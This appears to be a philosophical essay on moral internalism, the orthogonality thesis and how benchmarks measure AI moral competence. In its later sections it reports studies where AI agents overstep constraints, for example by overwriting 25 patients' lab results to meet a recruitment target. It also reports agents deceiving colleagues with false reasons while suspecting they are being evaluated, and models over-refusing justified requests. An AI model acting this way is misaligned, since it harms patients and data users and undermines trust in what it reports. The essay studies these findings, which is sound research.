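Externalists reply that a good person can care both about doing right and about the particular things that are right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues that a desire to be moral can lead someone who judges that she ought to help to want to help, and that the desire to help may then last without the desire to be moral. This is a good answer for the cases that matter most to moral reflection, in which a person has just concluded that something new is important but may not care about it yet. A general wish to do right would give her a reason to start.

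Smith's observation is also about people who are already good and strong-willed, so it tells us little about an agent that is neither. His account of moral judgement would apply to such an agent too. He holds that to judge an act right is to believe that one would want oneself to do it if fully rational. An agent that believed this but had no desire to do the act would be incoherent, and a good reasoner should correct that. But this would help only if the agent formed the belief. A paperclip maximiser might conclude that a fully rational version of itself would still want paperclips, unless all rational agents converge on the same desires.

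### Someone who agrees and doesn't care

The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments but is entirely unmoved by them. David Brink made the amoralist central to the case for externalism. The old question of why we should be moral seems to make sense even when the person asking accepts that morality requires something of them and is indifferent to it.

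Svavarsdóttir describes a man called Patrick, who could help a politically persecuted stranger at no apparent risk to himself. When a woman who has taken risks to help such a stranger urges him to help, he agrees that he has a moral obligation but says he isn't interested. Most internalists would say Patrick is insincere, irrational or confused about what "obligation" means. R. M. Hare suggested that people like this use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others call right and wrong. For example, a criminal hoping for a shorter sentence may tell the judge that what he did was "wrong".

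Some amoralists surely do speak this way. But Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists have the burden of proof, since they rule out simple indifference as an explanation of Patrick's behaviour before examining his case. She also suggests that amoralists seem strange because we expect anyone who bothers to make moral judgments to care about morality at least a little. The strangeness should disappear if we learn of another reason for making them. Language models are an obvious example. Developers train them to answer questions, including moral ones, so a model's ability to produce a careful verdict on Patrick is no evidence that the verdict would affect what it did in his place.

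Ordinary people don't clearly agree with internalists, who often say that their view is part of the ordinary concept of a moral judgment. Shaun Nichols found that most of the people he asked thought psychopaths could understand moral requirements without being motivated by them. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, found that laypeople's intuitions gave "surprisingly little support" to the best-known versions of internalism.

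Adina Roskies looked for real amoralists among patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, such as EVR. She argued in 2003 that internalists face a dilemma. If they say that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational, and "practically rational" just means being motivated to do what one judges best, their claim is true by definition and uninformative about moral judgment in particular. If they make a stronger claim, the patients are a "walking counterexample", because they make normal moral judgments but don't reliably act on them. They also lack the usual electrical skin response to emotionally charged material, which Roskies took as evidence that they lacked motivation.

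The skin response is weak evidence, because it measures emotional arousal and a person can want something calmly. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued that the patients are motivated when they make moral judgments, and Michael Cholbi doubted that they have moral beliefs at all. EVR is also a poor example of an amoralist, because his failure to act on a moral judgment need not mean he was indifferent to morality, just as his trouble choosing a restaurant didn't mean he was indifferent to food.

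Psychopaths look more like amoralists, since many pursue their own interests energetically. Internalists answer that psychopaths don't fully grasp moral concepts. The philosopher Victor Kumar argues that both sides tend to rely on their own theory of moral judgment to decide whether psychopaths make moral judgments. He treats moral judgment as a psychological kind identified by several typical features, and concludes that psychopaths' capacity for it is impaired but not absent. On this reading, psychopaths don't refute internalism, but Kumar thinks internalism still has a problem because it can't explain their deficits. His view fits the evidence reasonably well, since psychopaths seem to reason slightly worse about morality than other people do and to care much less about others.

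### Three premises that would make a superintelligence moral

If internalism were true, it might offer a way to defeat the orthogonality thesis. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered this among several possible weaknesses in standard predictions about AI goals, and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". The argument has three premises:

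1. Some moral claims are objectively true, a view called moral realism.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

If all three premises are true, a superintelligence whose goal was to make paperclips would learn that it ought not to destroy humanity to make them, and would give up the plan. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Someone who was 70 percent confident in each premise, and thought them independent, would be only about 34 percent confident in all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

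The third premise is much stronger than the internalism that most internalists defend. Unconditional internalism guarantees some motive, but as Bostrom pointed out, other desires might override it. Conditional internalism guarantees a motive only if the system meets a condition, such as being psychologically normal, which a machine could easily fail to meet by human standards. Deferred internalism might even allow that a completely unmoved machine makes real moral judgments, if it learned them from a community of people who are moved by them.

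The premises also conflict with the Humean theory of motivation, a popular view on which a belief motivates someone only in combination with a desire. Believing that an antibiotic will cure an infection makes a patient take it only if she wants to be cured. If beliefs never motivate alone and moral judgments always motivate, moral judgments can't simply be beliefs. Many internalists conclude that these judgments are closer to desires and that there are no objective moral facts, which contradicts the first premise. A defender of all three premises therefore has to reject the Humean theory, as McDowell does, or reconcile it with both realism and internalism, as Smith tries to do.

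Even a superintelligence that satisfied all three premises might not be safe for people. Häggström recalls a scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. A moral superintelligence would then convert all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which is not human brains. Bostrom suggested reserving the Milky Way for humans and giving up almost all of the rest of the universe.

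### What internalism would rule out

Dung accepts unconditional internalism for the sake of argument but says that the conclusion still doesn't follow. He reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what such judgments will cause. Internalism allows that a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the superintelligence would not have sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

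Björklund and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher Jon Tresan, compare moral judgments to planets. An object counts as a planet only if it orbits a star, but the definition doesn't keep it there. If the object drifted away, it would stop being a planet. Similarly, if a state of mind counts as a moral judgment only when motivation accompanies it, an AI could have everything except the motivation, and we would have to call its state something else.

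Dung's reply works against this kind of internalism but is less effective against philosophers who think that grasping a moral truth produces the motivation to act on it. On McDowell's view, a person who properly sees another's need has a reason that moves her. An unmoved superintelligence would therefore have a gap in its understanding, which would be odd in a mind that understands nearly everything else better than we do. Dung says that whatever stops amoralists from making moral judgments is unrelated to their intelligence. McDowell could deny this, but he would then need to explain why an AI could not predict and explain all human behaviour, including moral behaviour, without this kind of insight. If an AI could do so without it, the insight would seem to come from a separate faculty.

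Armstrong leaves moral realism aside, because philosophers can't currently settle it by observation, and asks which systems people could build. His argument is still a problem for anyone who accepts Häggström's three premises. Suppose engineers connect an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, to a less intelligent AI with some goal, such as making paperclips. The second AI asks the oracle which of its options would produce the most paperclips, then takes that option. Together they form a superintelligent system with that goal. If every superintelligence had to be moral, nobody could build this combination.

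Armstrong finds that implausible, since any superintelligence needs to predict the results of its actions, and it would be strange if only systems with certain goals could do so. He adds that designers with immoral goals would do everything they could to stop their system from drifting towards morality, and that their efforts would have to fail every time. A defender of the three premises could reply that the oracle would know the moral truths too, and would refuse to answer. That reply is consistent, but it implies that even a system built only to answer questions would acquire moral motives from what it knew. It seems more likely that the oracle could correctly answer "Would this be wrong?" as readily as "Would this make more paperclips?", and that the AI in charge would never ask the first question.

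### What philosophers believe

Dung points out that the premises are fairly popular, citing the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. His figures are for specialists in metaethics, who study the nature of moral judgment. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the figures for everyone who answered: 1,719 people for the question on realism and 1,429 for the question on motivation.

| Accept or lean towards | All respondents | Metaethicists |
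|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 62.1% | 65.4% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| Internalism | 41.0% | 41.2% |
| Externalism | 39.3% | 44.8% |

The survey had no question about whether respondents accepted both realism and internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 25 percent of all respondents would hold both (0.62 × 0.41). The real share is probably smaller, since realists are, in Dung's view, clearly more likely than others to be externalists. The internalism question also didn't distinguish between versions, so many of the 41 percent may accept only a conditional one.

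According to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, 12 percent of the philosophers surveyed were undecided about internalism and 6 percent thought the question too unclear to answer. In a comparison designed to track changes since 2009, support for internalism fell from 35 to 30 percent and support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 percent. These results don't settle the matter, but they are a reason not to rely on internalism to make AI systems safe.

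### How much conclusions change conduct

However moral judgment is defined, researchers can measure how closely people's conduct follows their moral conclusions. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother, and checked some of the answers against direct evidence of behaviour. The ethicists held stricter views on some matters but did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any of the eight.

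The gap between judgment and behavior was clearest for meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the professors outside philosophy.

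These totals don't by themselves prove that anyone acted against their own opinion, because the 40 percent of ethicists who did not condemn meat could have eaten all of it. That would be surprising, though. Outside philosophy, at most about 56 percent of those who did not condemn meat had eaten it that evening, a figure that assumes everyone who condemned it had avoided it. If ethicists who did not condemn meat ate it no more often than that, about a quarter or more of the ethicists who condemned it had eaten it too.

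An unconditional internalist could say that those ethicists felt some reluctance and ate the meat anyway. The study doesn't refute this, and it's hard to imagine a study of behaviour that could, since a motive can be too weak to show. But a motive that rarely changes an agent's behaviour is little help in predicting what the agent will do. Schwitzgebel and Rust also compared people who had chosen different careers, and people might become ethicists for reasons that affect their conduct.

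Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer avoided that difficulty with an experiment in four large philosophy classes. They assigned 1,143 students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article on the topic, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity.

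The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for nearly 500 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52 percent in the other. So a short course of moral argument seems to have changed what some people bought, which is better evidence than a change in what they said. The receipts don't show how long the effect would last, and the researchers could not tell which part of the teaching caused it. If the video was the main cause, the students may have responded more to the sight of suffering animals than to their own conclusions.

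Together, the studies suggest that moral conclusions do move people, but modestly and unevenly. Externalists would expect this because people differ in how much they want to be moral, and internalists can explain it by adding that other motives compete. Neither study shows what would happen in an agent without ordinary human desires, since even the students who came to oppose factory farming presumably disliked cruelty to animals before the class.

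### A faculty or one more goal

If externalists are right, general reasoning could lead the logistics system to conclude that its delivery target is wrong, but the motive to act on that would have to come from elsewhere. That motive need not be a separate faculty. If engineers gave the system something like Svavarsdóttir's desire to be moral, it would use its ordinary reasoning to work out what is right, and the desire would motivate it to do it. In Häggström's terms, punctual delivery would then be only part of its final goal, which would also include replacing its target with a worthier one.

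This goal is unusual, though not unique, in that the agent doesn't know in advance what it will require. Someone who wants to follow her doctor's advice or obey the law also has to find out what the advice or the law is, and few people would say she needs a special faculty to be motivated by what she learns.

The system would also need to give the goal of being moral enough weight. Rewriting the target would make an expected 500 more parcels late each day. If the system's desire to be moral counted for as much as 200 punctual parcels, its moral conclusion would move it, as internalists require, but it would still keep its target. It would change the target only if the desire counted for more than 500. Conduct therefore depends on how a moral motive ranks among an agent's other motives. Internalism doesn't settle that, except in the overriding version, which philosophers reject.

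Something closer to a faculty does seem to be missing in patients like EVR, who often failed to act on their conclusions, moral or otherwise. An AI system that carries out long and complicated plans can't have that problem to the same degree, because it already acts on its conclusions about parcels. It would lack only the desire to act on its moral conclusions as well.

Brink suggests that if sympathy is a deep part of human nature, as Hume thought, most people will want to do what they think morality requires, even though the judgment itself doesn't guarantee that desire. Railton points to people's general concern with being able to justify their conduct from an impartial standpoint. Both explanations depend on facts about human beings. Engineers might be able to train a similar desire into an AI system, but on either account they would have no reason to expect it to appear just because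 the system got better at reasoning.

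## What tests of AI moral ability measure

Most tests of AI moral ability don't give the model a chance to act on its moral conclusions, so they can't show whether it would. Many show only that the model can say what people consider right or wrong.

### What each kind of test needs

Researchers could test the logistics system's moral knowledge by showing it a crash report and asking whether anything in the report matters morally. It passes if it labels the driver's injury as a harm. The test needs only a case, a question and an answer that nearly everyone accepts, so a computer can mark thousands of responses.

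A test of moral reasoning needs a case in which considerations conflict, and a way to judge the argument as well as the verdict. For example, researchers might ask an AI system for an essay on whether a company's delivery target justifies long night shifts that lead to crashes. A good essay would weigh the injuries against the customers' needs and the drivers' pay, and would consider how many crashes shorter shifts would prevent. Researchers also need related cases, to check whether the system gives the same considerations similar weight in each.

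To test reflective moral competence, researchers must not raise the moral question themselves. They would give the system its ordinary job, with the crash reports scattered among fuel bills and traffic data, and enough freedom to change its schedules and either change the target or ask the company to change it. The system would pass if it raised the injuries unprompted, concluded for good reasons that the target did not justify them, and then changed its plans.

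In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar similarly distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. He notes that someone can be terrible at understanding reasons and still be intuitively disposed to do the right thing. Such a person has practical competence but may never have examined a goal.

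### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a co-author who defends the view that people reach moral judgments by ordinary inference, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." Competence in this sense is closer to good moral reasoning than to reflective moral competence, because a system could respond to all the right considerations in other people's dilemmas without ever examining its own goals.

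Language models can do well on the standard moral tests by imitation, because their training data includes the tests and commentary on them. GPT-4 scored about as high as graduate students on the Defining Issues Test, according to MINT Lab's research overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*. A student with that score has at least recognised which considerations are principled, but a model may be imitating the many published discussions of dilemmas such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife.

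Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial tests, with new questions that a model will get wrong if it guesses from familiar ones. One example involves artificial insemination within a family. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two related cases. A man wants a child with his wife but doesn't know that he is infertile, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent and full disclosure. A model that only associated the situation with incest might condemn both in the same terms.

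Changing the format of a question can also expose imitation. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

Other tests would check whether a model responds to the morally relevant details of a case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues want researchers to vary many such details in each question. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant detail changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. This is hard to test because one detail can alter the importance of another, so researchers have to test details in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten details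 with two possible values each give 1,024 versions of a single case.

A good enough imitator could pass these tests too, if it had learned how people respond to almost every combination. It would be a very useful adviser, but its answers might reveal little about its own values. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that compared the abstract values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed on one questionnaire with their judgments of concrete cases on another. The values accounted for only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in the judgments, compared with 17 to 38 percent in people. Those models are several generations old, but the comparison is still useful because an imitator doesn't need to make its answers to the two questionnaires consistent.

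Values also differ between societies, and better questions cannot remove that problem. Haas and colleagues suggest that researchers may eventually need a global initiative to develop tests for particular cultures.

### What 69 papers tested

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. It classifies the papers by their datasets (the cases given to the models), the behaviours they examined, and their scoring metrics. A paper can fall into several categories.

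| Part of the test | What researchers did | Papers (of 69) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Used a fixed set of cases | 66 |
| Dataset | Relied on artificial dilemmas | 37 |
| Dataset | Used cases from real life | 14 |
| Dataset | Let models act in an interactive scenario | 2 |
| Behaviour | Examined verdicts | 68 |
| Behaviour | Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Behaviour | Examined whether models weigh the morally relevant features | 23 |
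| Behaviour | Examined whether models know when they need more information | 3 |
| Metric | Compared answers with a reference answer | 52 |
| Metric | Measured consistency | 28 |
| Metric | Judged the quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Metric | Judged whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 |

Almost all the papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed used cases in which someone had already picked out what mattered morally. The reviewers compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1 percent. They found only one paper in which models had to extract the moral details from a raw stream of information. All but eight papers used problems that a human would face, so there is little evidence about whether a model would question its own goals.

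None of the 69 papers established whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict, so a test of justifications may measure only how well a model writes them.

Snoswell and colleagues doubt that most moral problems have a single correct answer, so they would rather test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model gives verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them adequately, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This partly addresses the problem of plural values, but it sets a low standard for a powerful system. Lazar accepts that a libertarian who builds morality around selfish non-interference would count as reasonable, and wonders whether that is good enough for a superintelligence. The test might also pass Ben, the manager who reasoned his way to ignoring his drivers' injuries unless preventing them saved money.

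Lazar has become more optimistic about what models can do. His group generated more than 4,000 cases, kept the best 1,000 and told models to identify the morally relevant features in each. When the researchers added irrelevant details, distracting passages or a surrounding chat transcript, the models still picked out much the same features. Lazar concludes that this ability "basically seems solved" for short written cases. In the earlier and much smaller experiment by Kilov and colleagues, however, irrelevant detail had made some models do worse than the public. Lazar acknowledges that the new test may be too easy to tell good models apart. It also compared each model's answers with its own answers to the plain version, so a feature that a model missed both times would not count as a failure. And because the researchers again told the models to look for moral features, the test did not show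 whether they would notice those features unprompted.

### When norms conflict

A model that has learned good norms may still be unable to decide between them when they conflict. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between two kinds of "ought". A prima facie ought is a real moral reason that stronger reasons can override. An all-things-considered ought is the conclusion someone reaches after weighing all these reasons. For example, you have a prima facie duty to keep a promise, but if keeping it would stop you from preventing a serious accident, all things considered you ought to break it.

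Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, largely by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer. Millière argues that this strengthens dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt, without giving the model a capacity to weigh one norm against another. When a prompt triggers two conflicting dispositions, the model follows whichever one the wording makes stronger. People also rely on habit, especially when they are rushed or upset, but they can stop and think about which norm matters more in the situation.

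Suppose a parcel is late because the driver is in hospital, and a customer asks the logistics system why. The system has learned to be open with customers and to keep staff records private. If Millière is right, its answer may depend on whether the customer's message emphasises honesty or privacy. Researchers could check this by varying the wording and the stakes one at a time.

Lazar describes a test similar to the second half of this. He and two colleagues had models respond to people who wanted help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, while in other cases a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, and Grok helped in many cases where it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases noticeably better. The GPT and Grok results fit Millière's description of a disposition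 that operates whatever the stakes, but the differences between companies suggest that the problem comes from particular training methods and not from language models as such. Lazar also blames training.

Millière considered whether models that write out their reasoning before they answer would do better. He found that one of them, DeepSeek R1, sometimes noted a safety concern and then ignored it. If models reason well about mathematics but can't use the same ability to settle conflicts between norms, that would count against the general-reasoning view. But the problem may be one of motive, because a model may be able to weigh norms and still have a stronger disposition to do what the user wants.

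More recent evidence suggests that models do deliberate about such conflicts, though not always honestly. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which AI agents assigned tasks on behalf of employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told a colleague in confidence that she wanted to avoid working with Bob, who had repeatedly harassed women and made sexist comments. One of them had to work with him, and other agents kept asking for reasons. Alice's agent could not be honest, keep her secret and get her the other task all at once. It could reveal the reason, refuse to give one, accept the task with Bob, or mislead the others.

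Of 140 agents using models with publicly available weights, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of those 135, 107 gave a false or misleading reason, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone. When the researchers gave no instruction about confidentiality, 71 percent of agents revealed the secret, compared with 1 percent when strongly instructed to keep it. Millière would expect the prompt to change behaviour in this way, but an instruction to keep a secret is also a good reason to keep it.

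Many people would lie to protect a colleague from someone who had harassed her, so the deception itself may not be a moral failure. An agent that weighed honesty against Alice's safety and decided that a lie was justified would have shown some competence. These agents were able to deliberate, but they used that ability to excuse what they were already trying to do. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged evidence against a claim and then concluded that the claim was not false.

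### Tests of conduct

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents keep to ethical, legal and safety constraints when breaking them would improve a performance figure. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The other 25 narrowly miss the limit for a lab result. One model decided that these results were probably data entry errors and overwrote all 25.

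Violation rates for 12 models ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Each model also judged the records of its own runs. Grok 4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical, and the other models that had broken constraints recognised between 61 and 96 percent of theirs. The models mostly had the moral knowledge they needed but did not act on it. They may have lacked the motive, or they may not have seen the question as a moral one until someone asked them to judge it.

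The setting also made a large difference. Agents preparing data for a journal article committed violations in 66.7 percent of runs, while agents doing almost the same job for a grant renewal did so in 4.5 percent. A model that responded only to morally relevant details would probably have treated the two jobs much more alike.

Claude Opus 4.7's perfect record is good evidence of how it behaves in these scenarios but little evidence of reflective moral competence. The prompts listed the constraints, so an agent could score perfectly by following them carefully. *EEFA* (2026), a proposal for scoring agents, comes closer to testing whether they notice a problem unprompted. To illustrate its scoring method, it describes a hypothetical agent that has to extract totals from a folder of invoices that also contains an unrelated document with personal information. A high-scoring agent would identify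 the document as sensitive without copying its contents.

None of these tests fully measures reflective moral competence. In Taraz and colleagues' test, the agents discover the conflict themselves in old messages, but other agents then press them about it, and the goal of avoiding Bob is Alice's rather than the agents' own. In Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent can miss its target for moral reasons, but the researchers did not examine whether the agent had come to think the target itself was bad.

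### Evidence that a goal has changed

Suppose the logistics system announced, unprompted, that its delivery target was not worth the injuries and that it had adopted a better one. Human writing is full of people describing changes of heart, so the system could write this without having changed, and its choices would be better evidence of a change than its announcement.

The new goal would have to conflict with the old one, because if shorter shifts made deliveries more punctual, a system with either goal would choose them. Researchers could therefore set up the records so that shorter shifts make 500 more parcels late each day. Some copies of the system could get records in which crashes injure drivers, and others could get records in which crashes cause the same delays and expense but only damage vans. A system that still aimed only for punctuality would leave the night shifts unchanged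 in both versions. If it had revised its goal because of the injuries, it would shorten the shifts only in the version where drivers are hurt.

A system that had cared about injuries from the start would do the same, so researchers would also need to measure its choices before it examined the target. They could then compare those choices with its later ones in situations it had never discussed. If the system accepted 500 late parcels to prevent one injury on the night shift, but would not accept 20 to prevent an equally serious injury on an icy road, it would have changed the night-shift schedule but not its goal.

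Comparing choices before and after reflection only works if the choices are fairly stable to begin with. Lazar's group tested this with sets of seven statements, each describing more of something good or bad than the last. They checked whether a model's preference for a statement over an unrelated alternative changed steadily along the set. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent on this measure of coherence, compared with 10 percent for a model without the usual fine-tuning. When preferences are this uneven, a single changed choice could easily be noise.

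The change would also have to last when the system had no reason to think it was being tested. Taraz and colleagues' agents often wrote that they might be in an evaluation, and a system that suspected this might shorten the shifts to please the evaluators. Persistence is harder to define because a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so its new goal might exist only in its notes. If researchers deleted the notes, the model might go back to the night shifts. The model itself would not have changed, but the model and its notes together might have revised the goal, much as a forgetful person can keep a resolution by writing it down.

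It would be reckless to design a test that a system could pass only by overriding the people in charge of it. The company sets the delivery target, so asking the company to lower it should count as acting on the conclusion. If the company refused, researchers could still look at how the system used its remaining discretion. For example, if two schedules both met the target, they could check whether the system chose the safer one even though the other would deliver slightly more parcels on time.

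## What each view predicts about the abilities of AI systems

The general-reasoning view and the three forms of the separate-faculty view predict different capability profiles, which are patterns of strengths and weaknesses across abilities.

By late 2026, AI systems had become extremely good at some kinds of reasoning. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found by working with the company's Claude model. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). AI companies also use AI in their own research, and METR, which evaluates AI models, has published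 an independent assessment of how much AI research and development at Anthropic had sped up by October 2026. A defender of the general-reasoning view should expect moral abilities to have improved greatly too, at least on moral tasks no harder than these.

### Five observations

Researchers can look for evidence in five ways. They can compare models' moral scores with their general scores, and see which abilities develop first. They can train a model on mathematics and code, or give it longer to reason, and check whether its moral abilities improve. They can also alter its values and see what else changes.

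| Observation | General-reasoning view | Inputs form | Motivation form | Framing form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between moral and general scores | High on every kind of moral test | High where human writing supplies the premises, lower in new kinds of case | High for what models conclude, low for what they do | High when the question signals that morality is at stake, low otherwise |
| Order of arrival | Moral reflection arrives with other tasks of equal difficulty | Moral judgment arrives when training supplies the inputs, early or late | Good moral arguments arrive before conduct that follows them | Good answers arrive before the habit of raising the question |
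| Transfer from training in mathematics and code | Moral reflection improves too | Consistency improves, starting premises do not | Arguments improve, conduct does not | Answers improve, noticing does not |
| Effect of longer reasoning | Better conclusions and better conduct | More coherent views, but no better ones if the inputs are poor | Better conclusions, little change in conduct | Better plans, but still no moral question |
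| What remains after values are altered | Other reasoning suffers, or the model reasons its way back | Reasoning intact, moral verdicts changed | Reasoning and moral knowledge intact, conduct changed | Reasoning and answers intact, moral questions no longer raised |

Written dilemmas on familiar subjects don't help much in deciding between these views. Every view should predict that better reasoners will do better on them, because human writing supplies the premises, the question supplies the moral framing, and the model doesn't have to act on its answer. The views differ mostly in what they predict about new kinds of cases, how models act, and moral questions that nobody has asked them.

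A simple test could also distinguish the three forms of the separate-faculty view. Suppose the logistics system plans superbly but keeps its drivers on dangerous night shifts, and someone asks it whether the delivery target is worth the injuries. If it thinks about this and asks the company to lower the target, it lacked only a prompt. If it agrees that the target isn't worth the injuries but schedules the same shifts the next day, it lacks a motive. If it reasons carefully and sees nothing wrong with the injuries, it lacks a moral input. A system could lack more than one of these.

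The views differ in how much transfer they predict. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists abilities that philosophy shares with other subjects, including the skills of logic and mathematics, the analytic reasoning of lawyers, the humility of good forecasters, and the feeling for language and story that literature requires. Training in mathematics might improve some of these much more than others. A model that had practised only proofs could become very good at finding contradictions in a company's safety policy but no better at seeing why a driver might be afraid to report a crash. Moderate transfer would be hard to interpret because every view allows for some. It would be more informative if mathematical training improved legal analysis and literary criticism but not moral reflection.

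Defenders of the general-reasoning view disagree about what should happen when someone alters a model's values. Müller and Cannon's argument suggests that a capable model with bad values could come to see what is wrong with them. Railton conjectures that removing moral sensitivity would damage other abilities. Häggström thinks that all reasoning serves some goal, so he should expect neither. On his account, a model with new goals would reason well in pursuit of those goals. If developers can change a model's values without damaging its reasoning, as fine-tuning experiments try to establish, that would count against Railton's conjecture but not against everyone who thinks moral reasoning is ordinary reasoning.

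### One ability behind every test

The simplest mathematical version of the general-reasoning view is a one-factor model, in which a single general ability contributes to every test. The loading of a test is the correlation between that ability and scores on the test. If the scores and the ability each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each score is

score = loading × general ability + everything else,

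where "everything else" covers luck and any skill peculiar to that test. To find the correlation between two tests, we multiply each model's two scores together and average the results over many models. The peculiar parts drop out of the average, because the one-factor model assumes that they are unrelated to general ability and to each other. That leaves

correlation = loading of one test × loading of the other.

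If a coding test and a moral test both have loadings of 0.9 on general ability, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so models that code well will usually do well on the moral test. If the moral test's loading is only 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.27, and general ability accounts for 9 percent of the variation in moral scores (0.3<sup>2</sup>) rather than 81 percent.

A moral test can have a low loading on the general factor just because it is a poor test, so a correlation of 0.27 would not by itself refute the general-reasoning view. If graders can't agree on what makes a good moral argument, the scores will be mostly noise, which doesn't correlate with anything. Researchers could check for this by adding a second moral test. If both moral tests have loadings of 0.3, the one-factor model predicts a correlation between them of only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Noise could not explain an actual correlation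 of 0.6, which would mean that the tests share something besides general ability. That need not be a moral faculty, because a company that works hard to train good conduct might raise its models' scores on both tests.

A correlation of 0.81 would not settle the question either. Developers have improved their data, computing power and safety training over the same few years, so two unrelated abilities would both be higher in a model from 2026 than in one from 2023. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models released at about the same time. They would still need to know whether the moral test measured more than moral knowledge, which a model would learn from the same text as history and law.

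### Why a shared ability can arrive late

Planning and moral reflection could develop at different times even if they draw on the same ability. Children use the same general ability to learn addition and algebra, but they learn addition years earlier.

Suppose we could measure general ability in levels. Dangerous planning, such as working out how to stop anyone from switching the system off, needs level 5. Sound revision of goals needs level 6. If ability rises by one level a year, then

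gap = (6 − 5) / 1 = 1 year.

During that year, systems could make dangerous plans but could not reliably find the fault in a bad goal, even though no separate faculty was involved. If ability rose by two levels a year, the gap would be six months. The shorter gap might be no safer, because systems that improve faster may also do more each month.

The example shows a gap in Müller and Cannon's argument. They claim that a mind able to plan its way to world domination could also question its goals. This is reassuring only if questioning goals well is no harder than planning world domination, and their account of frame widening gives no reason to think so. Questioning goals might be easier, since people of ordinary ability sometimes conclude that they have been living for the wrong things, and very few of them could plan a coup. But it may be easy for them because they have other values to judge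 a goal by.

Defenders of the general-reasoning view could also use difficulty as an excuse. If systems passed level 6 and still didn't revise bad goals, they could say that revision must need level 8. Researchers would therefore need to estimate the difficulty of moral reflection from something other than systems' failures at it. They might use a non-moral task with a similar structure, such as noticing, weeks into a research project, that the assigned question is not worth answering. If systems became good at abandoning pointless projects but not harmful ones, difficulty would be a poor explanation for the failure to revise bad goals.

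### Questions without an answer key

AI systems might also be worse at ethics than at mathematics because nobody can reliably mark their answers to ethical questions. Developers train models on mathematics and code partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Such checking can extend even to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alpöge released as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, and several independently written programs confirmed that the proof was valid.

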